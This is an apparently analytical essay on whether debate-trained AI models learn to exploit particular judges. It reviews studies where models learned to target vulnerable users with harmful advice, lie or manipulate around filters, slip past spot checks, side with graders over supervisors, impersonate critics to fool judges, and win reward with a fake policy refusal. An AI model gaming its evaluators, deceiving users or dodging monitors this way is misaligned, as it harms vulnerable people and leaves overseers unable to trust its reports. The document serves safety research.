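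They also trained agents only against the random strategies and tested them against particular strategies. These agents adapted to each opponent and settled on the best response within a single game. The random strategies hardly ever repeated, so the agents can't have memorised them and had instead learned a general method for assessing an opponent from its behaviour.

The researchers also tried telling the agents whom they faced, by giving them either the opponent's exact strategy or a flag that marked the opponent as another learner. The agents then didn't need to infer this, and learning agents defected against each other instead of cooperating. In debate, hiding judges' names removes the easiest way to target them, but a debater can then benefit from learning to infer which judge it faces.

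A debater gets much less information about its judge than an agent gets from 100 rounds with immediate feedback. The judge may speak two or three times and give the verdict only at the end. But the agents in the prisoner's dilemma started out knowing nothing about people, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models change their answers towards positions stated in their context, whether those positions come from the user or another source. Models adopted a source's answer more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models more often followed the outside source. So a model can respond to a judge's stated views without training on that judge, but this comes from a general tendency to use what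 the context contains, not from a special skill at pleasing people.

A debater that has memorised what works on Ana and Dev loses that advantage when new judges arrive, whereas one that has learned to work out what persuades a judge from what the judge says keeps its advantage with anyone who talks. Memorising is possible when the same few people keep judging, but the second strategy is better when the pool is large and varied.

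### Three ways to deliver the reward

Whether any of this pays depends on how verdicts reach the debater. Suppose, as before, that Ana picks statistics over stories 70% of the time and Dev 30%. They judge equally often, and nine out of ten "how many?" questions come from Ana, as nine out of ten "who?" questions come from Dev. After "how many?", the side with statistics then wins

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

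of the time. Developers could turn these verdicts into rewards in three ways. The table shows how often the side with statistics wins under each, either in the judges' own verdicts or in the reward model's predictions.

| Source of the reward | After "how many?" | After "who?" |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' live verdicts | 66% | 34% |
| A pooled reward model that sees only the arguments | 50% | 50% |
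| A pooled reward model that also sees the judge's comments | 66% | 34% |

The debater gains by matching its style to the question when it receives live verdicts, but not when a reward model that sees only the arguments scores it.

When the reward model also receives the judge's comments, the incentive returns in full. Even though the developers have merged all the verdicts and removed every name, the best prediction of who wins still depends on what the judge asked. A well-fitted reward model will therefore score statistics higher after "how many?" and stories higher after "who?", with a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 0.66 in each case. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy (β = 0.1), the ideal policy would use statistics more than 99% of the time after "how many?", although the judges preferred them only 66% of the time.

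This design could even teach targeting faster than live verdicts would. The reward model learns about kinds of commenters, so verdicts from everyone who, like Ana, asks for numbers help it predict hers. It can also score as many practice debates as the developers like. The debater could then apply what it learned to a new judge who writes like Ana.

The arguments-only design is safer, but it can still give the reward model clues about the judge. If Ana hears all the medical debates, a reward model that sees the debate question will learn that statistics do well in medicine. The debaters' replies can also repeat what the judge asked. A speech that begins "You wanted to know how many people this affects" gives the reward model nearly as much information as the judge's own question would. To remove the per-judge reward, developers would have to assign topics to judges at random and exclude both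 the judge's words and the debaters' answers to them from the reward model's input.

Chatbot training already resembles the design with comments, because a chatbot's reward model usually receives the user's message. The reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement with whatever that user seems to believe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on pooled comparisons can produce a policy that endorses a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. This sycophancy differs from user to user, even though the same reward model scored the responses to all of them.

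The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied whether preference data and reward models favour answers that match the user's beliefs, stated or implied. People tended to prefer such answers, but the effect of optimising against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 varied with the kind of sycophancy. In one test, models gave more flattering feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as optimisation went on. In another, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 32 answers from an earlier model, which reduced the repetition of mistakes.

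*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, however, and the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A reward model that sees the user's words learns whatever link between words and choices the data contains, so it won't necessarily teach flattery. Nobody has measured how strong that link is for debate judges.

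### Would there be enough verdicts?

The most serious objection to all this is the shortage of data. Human verdicts are expensive, and each one records only who won, not whether the statistics, the tone or the closing sentence made the difference. Many training methods also compare several attempts at the same question. Soubki and colleagues could easily use eight answers per arithmetic problem, but a human judge would have to sit through eight debates on the same question.

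The table roughly estimates how many verdicts a debater needs from one judge to learn which of two styles works better. The calculation assumes that the debater uses each style half the time against an unchanging opponent and always knows who is judging. The middle column gives the number of verdicts after which the better style has a 90% chance of being ahead. The last column gives the number needed to meet a stricter standard that a researcher might use, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

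| Difference in win rate | Better style probably ahead | Difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | about 6 | about 25 |
| 20 points | about 40 | about 190 |
| 10 points | about 160 | about 780 |
| 5 points | about 660 | about 3,100 |

The middle column is probably more relevant to training, since a policy shifts a little after every verdict, whether or not the evidence so far is statistically significant. By that standard, a debater could learn a strong preference in an afternoon of judging. A weak one would take hundreds of verdicts from the same person, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for a full-time labeler. Anthropic's most prolific crowdworkers probably supplied thousands each.

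A debater needs many more verdicts to learn a judge's taste when it can't reliably tell which judge it faces. Suppose two judges have opposite tastes and a cue identifies the right one only 70% of the time. The difference the debater sees shrinks to 40% of its true size, and it needs about six times as many verdicts. Detecting a 10-point preference would then take about 1,000 verdicts given after that cue.

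The debater also has more than two styles to choose from. Finding a judge's favourite among 100 arguments takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the choice of argument only moves the chance of winning between 45% and 55%, each verdict provides at most 0.007 bits, so reliably finding the favourite takes at least 900 verdicts from that judge. If the chance ranges from 30% to 80%, the minimum is about 35. These minimums assume a perfect learner, and reinforcement learning uses data far less efficiently. So in a small pool of judges with plenty of verdicts, a debater could plausibly learn a judge's broad and strong preferences, but probably not fine distinctions between similar arguments.

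A debater also has more chances to learn simpler exploits that work on every judge. If all the judges in a pool of 25 are a little too impressed by long speeches, the debater can learn to write long speeches from every verdict, but it can learn about Ana from only one verdict in 25. *Physics of RL*, a post, builds a toy model of training in which a pattern of reasoning that helps in many environments can win out over separate skills for each one as the number of environments grows, provided that learning in one environment carries over to others. If each judge counts as an environment, the debater should first learn habits that work on every judge.

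Training did favour a simple shortcut in the arithmetic experiment. Without suggestions, the model learned to answer 99% of the problems correctly. With suggestions that were right 75% of the time, it learned in two of the three runs to follow them almost every time, even though this would earn the reward on only three problems in four.

But a debater won't necessarily stop at exploits that work on every judge. In self-play, both sides soon write long speeches, so length no longer wins debates. A debater can then win only by arguing better or by doing something that works on this particular judge. Finding out what the judge likes and supplying it helps with every judge who talks, so by the toy model's logic, training should favour this habit over memorising 25 separate tastes.

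Finally, training can only strengthen what the debater already does now and then. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied how often a model produced a target sentence before training, and found that the success of reinforcement learning depended on that frequency. Language models often use statistics and stories, so a debater would quickly receive different rewards for them from Ana and Dev. If Dev also had a weakness for arguments that mentioned his home town, the debater might never mention it and so never be rewarded for it.

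## Has selective targeting of evaluators been seen in training?

Researchers have seen selective targeting in chatbots, but not in debaters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to give harmful advice to users who would reward it and to treat the others properly, even when only 2% of users would reward the harmful advice. The study is the closest demonstration so far of what a debater might do to its judges.

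### Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, and some already train on them. The user is then also the labeler, so the conversation gives the chatbot some information about the labeler before it answers.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already been through safety training. In most settings, the same model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. In each round, the chatbot talked to a new set of users. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, trained the chatbot on both, and used the updated version in the next round. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need comparisons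 between answers.

At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The chatbot learned it within a few rounds in all four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user with a problem such as addiction wants an excuse to give in | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
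| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree, however extreme the view |

Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy-talk users vulnerable. The chatbot received notes about each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. In one comparison, a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users responded to a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to get through his shifts. It told him to go ahead when the notes described him as treating the chatbot's words as absolute truth, but urged him not to when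 they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

Vulnerable users got about as much harmful advice when they made up 2% of the population as when they made up a much larger share. In an accompanying post, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of vulnerable users in the training data probably matters more than their percentage.

The method of selecting training examples may also have contributed to the targeting. If all users' conversations are ranked together and every conversation with a vulnerable user ranks in the top sixteenth, vulnerable users supply 32% of the good examples despite being only 2% of users. A debate training run that learned equally from every verdict would not give a rare type of judge this extra influence.

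### Which cues are enough?

The word "gullible" is a strong hint, so the researchers tried weaker ones, with vulnerable users making up half the population.

| What set vulnerable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the notes: red if vulnerable, blue if not | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with "gullible" |
| Fairly clear differences in the first message, no notes | Also faster than with "gullible" |
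| Subtle differences in the first message, no notes | It struggled to tell users apart in one turn, but not in two |
| No difference before the conversation began | It acted harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others |

The colour result suggests that a cue doesn't have to mean anything, as long as it correlates with a difference in reward. A judge's habit of asking "how many?" could be such a cue. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the safety-trained chatbot more careful.

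The last row is the closest to a debate without an identity signal, because the chatbot could only learn about the user by talking to them. Its behaviour fitted the type of user in about 78% of conversations, but half the users in that test were vulnerable. The result with 2% of users vulnerable relied on the notes, and the researchers expect the error rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are. If 20% of ordinary users still got harmful advice when only 2% of users were vulnerable, most of the harm would fall on ordinary users, and the behaviour would hardly count as targeting.

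*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot may not target particular users when the cues about what they want are weak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The chatbot had no notes about which users wanted this, and their opening messages predicted it only slightly better than chance.

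The researchers then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of them to be at fault, and before training the chatbot sided with 34% of that half. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers during training. It rose almost as much for posters who asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The chatbot had lowered its standard for both groups, which is closer to pool-level overfitting than to individual targeting.

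When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot targeted people who wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became harder on people with other goals. This reproduces the main finding of Williams and colleagues with a different model and training algorithm.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other on hidden cues. Zhang and colleagues tested only the chatbot's first reply, so they would have missed any adapting to a user's reactions. They also marked users with a meaningless tag, much like the favourite colour, and saw no targeting. But they trained only one model this way, and it learned a different way to earn reward, so the question remains open.

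Larger models may be better at using subtle cues. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of three of the original settings. Half the users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harm each model did to vulnerable users than to others, and correlated this gap with model size. A correlation of 1 means that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 means the reverse.

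The correlation was −0.84 in therapy-talk, where notes described the user's character, but 0.81 in action-advice and 0.72 in political-questions, where models had to infer the type of user from writing style. The chatbot's role explains part of this reversal, since presenting it as a therapist in action-advice removed the positive correlation. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs of vulnerability but are also better at detecting and exploiting implicit ones. Debate judges would mostly give implicit signs, and current debaters would be far larger than any of these models.

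### Why spot checks would miss it

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to three-quarters of vulnerable users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, only 1.5% of conversations are harmful. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 22% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Otherwise, they would probably see only one or two, which could easily pass for ordinary mistakes.

Standard tests may not detect the behaviour because their questions don't contain the cue that triggers it. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

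Asking the chatbot about its behaviour doesn't help much either. The version trained with 10% vulnerable users said that recommending substance use was never excusable. When the researchers let it reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It rarely stated a harmful motive, so a reviewer searching its reasoning for a plan to exploit people would usually find none.

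Exploitation can be hard to recognise even in a transcript that contains it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money worries to push the goal. Guessing would have recognised exploitative replies with 50% accuracy. Detectors trained on labeled examples reached 79%, while language models without that training averaged at most 62%.

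This accuracy is too low for finding rare cases. If a detector is right 79% of the time on both exploitative and harmless replies, and 20 out of 1,000 replies are exploitative, it flags about 16 of those and 206 harmless ones. About 13 out of 14 flagged replies are therefore harmless. Jiang and colleagues also found that detection got worse for vulnerabilities missing from the training examples.

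With four debate judges, rarity would be less of a problem because each judge would hear a quarter of the debates. But a personal story told to Dev isn't harmful in itself, and neither a reviewer nor a judge can spot targeting from a single debate.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings. In therapy-talk, the chatbot's benchmark scores improved although it still gave harmful advice, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was solved.

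They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from those it missed. Among replies that passed the filter, those closer to being harmful received better ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from this to much worse behaviour. In therapy-talk, the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the few remaining conversations when the filter was eventually rejecting almost all of them.

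In the booking-assistance setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter had access to the booking tool's failure, and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive, but it still let these replies through. Every user in this setting rewarded such behaviour, so the result shows that filtering can produce subtler manipulation but does not show that it makes targeting subtler.

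Filtering debates would be harder. Safety training makes a chatbot somewhat less likely to recommend heroin, and a filter can detect the recommendation if it does. Neither would stop a debater from using statistics with Ana, because statistics are a normal part of arguing.

### From chatbot users to debate judges

The simulated users differ from debate judges in several ways, some of which make targeting look easier than it would be in debate. A language model instructed to play a gullible person probably rewards encouragement more consistently than a real person would. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of cost and ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual questions and code. Their result makes it more plausible that training can exploit real people, but it isn't evidence that models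 tell one person from another.

The chatbot also learned to recognise a type of person. It could not have memorised individuals, because the researchers never reused a starting situation within a run. It could learn the same behaviour from every vulnerable user, whereas a debater can learn Ana's peculiarities only from Ana's verdicts. However, each judge in a small persistent pool supplies much more than 2% of the data, and a debater could also learn about types of judge.

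Williams and colleagues doubt that models can usually target paid annotators, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer. They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because conversation reveals information about them. This exception applies to a debate judge who asks questions, but mostly not to one who only returns a verdict.

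These chatbots had no opponents, so nobody told the restaurant owner that methamphetamine would make things worse or that the chatbot was flattering him. An honest opponent could do both, and a judge who is trying to find the right answer has more reason to listen than a user who wants an excuse. But a trained opponent may also learn to target the judge. The chatbot experiments therefore show that training can produce selective behaviour, but not how much of it would remain if the chatbots faced opponents.

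### Acting on beliefs about a grader

To target Ana, a debater must learn what she rewards and act on it, even when its developers want something else. Recent work on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

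They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers double quotes

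A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Setting the grader against someone else matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume everyone shared it. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

They applied this method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, they made 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding habits, two directions of preference, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

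The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
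| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* gives another example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding habit, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

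The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues studied beliefs about one grader, not recognition of several. The documents told the models what that grader wanted, so the models didn't have to learn its preferences from rewards or work out which grader was present. A debater facing Ana and Dev without an identity signal would have to do both.

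## What have debate training runs shown about exploiting a fixed judge?

In the main debate training runs so far, a single fixed model has judged every debate. With only one judge, these runs can't show whether debaters would learn to tell judges apart and target them individually. They do show how easily debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses and how much an opponent helps the judge. Tests with other judges give some idea of whether they share those weaknesses.

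### Training without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not as a reward.

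In the simplest version, the policy wrote a solution without any debate, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell.

The policy had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opposing critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left over after lunch. The policy answered 128, which was wrong, and added a page of remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic, who took no part in this version. The judge followed the same steps as the policy and approved the answer. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

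To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 right answers and 3 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.77. A judge that accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones has an MCC of only 0.20, even though 72% of its verdicts are correct. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily.

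The tricks also worked on problems that the policy had never seen. When the team trained on only a fifth of the data, policies that learned from the correct answers did much worse on new problems, while those that learned from the judge lost less of their reward. The researchers concluded that convincing or hacking a judge generalises more easily than mathematics does. They reasoned that a judge may make the same mistakes on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. The same could be true of a human judge's taste. If Ana judged every debate, a debater could appeal to her liking for statistics in all of them.

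### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic received reward for the judge's votes against the solution.

The judge's MCC now stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

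| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. That gain is small, at two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

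Some of this stability may come from slower training, which alone could have delayed the hacking. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But critics that were frozen while the solver trained did no better than having no critic, which suggests that training a critic with the solver also contributed.

The solver no longer impersonated anyone when a critic was present, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Pretending that the critic has found no errors presumably works less well when the real critic speaks next.

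Having the judge compare two solutions did not work as a substitute for a critic. The team hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the policy learned to hack the judge even faster. RLHF for chatbots usually relies on this kind of comparison.

### The critic finds weaknesses too

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy would then collapse. They solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Even at 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate.

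The researchers think that debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. In the post, they suggest more generally that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The word limit also has a drawback, because 100 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error.

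The team could limit length because it could see what the critic was exploiting and could block it without banning any particular argument. A rule against exploiting Ana's liking for statistics would be much harder to write, since statistics are often the best evidence available.

Prompting the critic to be honest didn't work either. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. An instruction not to exploit individual judges might fail in the same way if exploiting them increased the critic's reward.

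When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a critic for getting the standard judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly. Another experiment had shown that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so knowing which solutions were right wasn't enough to persuade this judge.

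Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent project in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge. That project trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it first said the solution looked correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The published results come from a single random seed, but the critic learned similar behavior, more slowly, with a stronger judge.

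A judge this unreliable can still teach the solver to give correct answers. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, only 35% of the judge's verdicts are correct. But a correct solution still earns four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so the solver keeps improving. A developer who looked only at the solver's accuracy would not notice that the critic was making the judge reject most correct solutions.

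Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants from debate. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what the critic says as long as that answer improves. Someone who wants to rely on the verdicts or on the debaters' honesty has more reason to worry.

### Picking the best argument instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for the same effects in 2026 without training anything. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a weaker open model judge them, and calculated what would happen if a developer drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked most. If r is a solution's rank, with 50 the judge's favourite, then

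probability of keeping the solution = (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, the judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of being chosen, the same as every other solution. With n = 20, its chance rises to 33%. Raising n therefore imitates the effect of training towards whatever the judge prefers.

The main experiments used 28 problems. On programming tasks and formal proofs, more pressure raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the solver was overfitting to the judge. On visual puzzles, the same pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting on the programming tasks and proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on average.

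One of the group's examples shows that a confident counterexample can persuade a judge even when its arithmetic is wrong. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critic tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to fit them all, and could say only that it was almost certainly wrong. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said that for a network with two arms of length one, the answer should be 4, while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The formula was indeed wrong, but the correct value is 5, so both critics had made arithmetic mistakes, and the judge had evidently not checked the counterexample.

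The studies by Arcadia Alignment and by Kenton and colleagues seem to disagree about critics, since a fixed critic gave nearly all the benefit in one and none in the other. The difference may arise because a solver in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks on one problem and use it on the next, whereas best-of-n selection treats each problem separately. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and notes that training may favour tricks that work on a judge in every debate. A debater would need to learn across questions to exploit Ana's or Dev's tastes, so best-of-n experiments would probably underestimate how much a debater could do this.

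### Do the same tricks fool other judges?

If a trick learned from one judge also works on others, it probably exploits a shared bias. If it works only on the judge that supplied the reward, it exploits an idiosyncrasy, unless the other judges resist it because they are more capable. For example, a wrong proof that fools a weak mathematician but not a strong one exploits a gap in skill, and is little evidence of whether two equally good judges have different tastes.

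Arnesen and colleagues ran the earliest such test in debate training in 2024, when they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of the stories that the debaters quoted. After debate training, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. The team also trained consultants, which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

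The researchers then showed arguments from different stages of training to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what was "idiosyncratically convincing" to the training judge. The speeches fit this explanation. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though that figure was very noisy, and their second speeches mostly repeated quotations from their first.

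The debaters' advantage could have shrunk before the other judge despite the correlation of 0.98. If three versions of a debater won 30%, 50% and 70% of the time before one judge and 48%, 50% and 52% before another, the correlation would be 1, but the improvement would be only a tenth as large before the second judge. Both judges were also from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so they may have shared weaknesses. Still, having an opponent seems to have made it harder to win with tricks that worked on only one judge.

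Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how much of a learned exploit carries over to other judges. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of its answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave wrong answers from before and after training to judges that had not been involved in the training.

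| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 points |

Nearly all of the rise carried over to the next larger Qwen model, but only about a third carried over to Llama. Gemma's result is harder to interpret because it already accepted so many wrong answers that it had little room to get worse. So part of what the policy learned exploited a bias shared by all five judges, and part was probably specific to the Qwen family.

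A stricter panel, which accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all did, went from accepting 44% of wrong answers to 55%. (These figures and those in the table come from one of three runs. The panel's average after training was 65% across the three.) When Zhou used the panel's decision as the reward, the panel ended up accepting 73% of wrong answers. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% to 85%, so training against several judges at once had pushed the policy towards errors that also fooled a new judge.

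The size of these effects depends on how often the policy is wrong. Acceptance can't rise above 100%, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the error rate. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short format with little reasoning, and the gap reached 74 points out of a possible 79. With normal reasoning and 84% accuracy, the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. Hacking also depended partly on chance, as a Gemma model learned it in three of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

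Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, yet as a judge it accepted 72% of the wrong answers, even when told to recompute the solution itself. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judges' main problem therefore wasn't a lack of mathematical ability. Seeing an answer first had apparently biased the model's own working, much as belief bias can affect a person's. But writing an answer first helps only judges who can solve the problem, and debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone. Zhou also points out that these experiments had no opponent and that debate is a different mechanism.

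In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes in one set of experiments. Their standard was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used each one as the only judge when training a policy. Some judges scored answers immediately and others reasoned first. One group of reasoning judges had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

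| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect) | Did the policy also score well with gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |

Every judge in the table eventually gave its policy close to the maximum reward. The policies trained against the first two judges ended up with low scores from gpt-oss-120b, so their exploits had not carried over. The policy trained against the third ended up with a very high score, although that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b no more than the others did. Ordinary agreement between two judges therefore doesn't predict whether the same exploits will work on both.

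The high score came from exploiting the judge, not from good answers. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a Llama model trained with the third judge refused and said that a platform policy prohibited writing text. It then wrote a line announcing the end of its response, praised its own refusal and quoted a made-up policy that forbade exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected, and gpt-oss-120b kept giving it high scores even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

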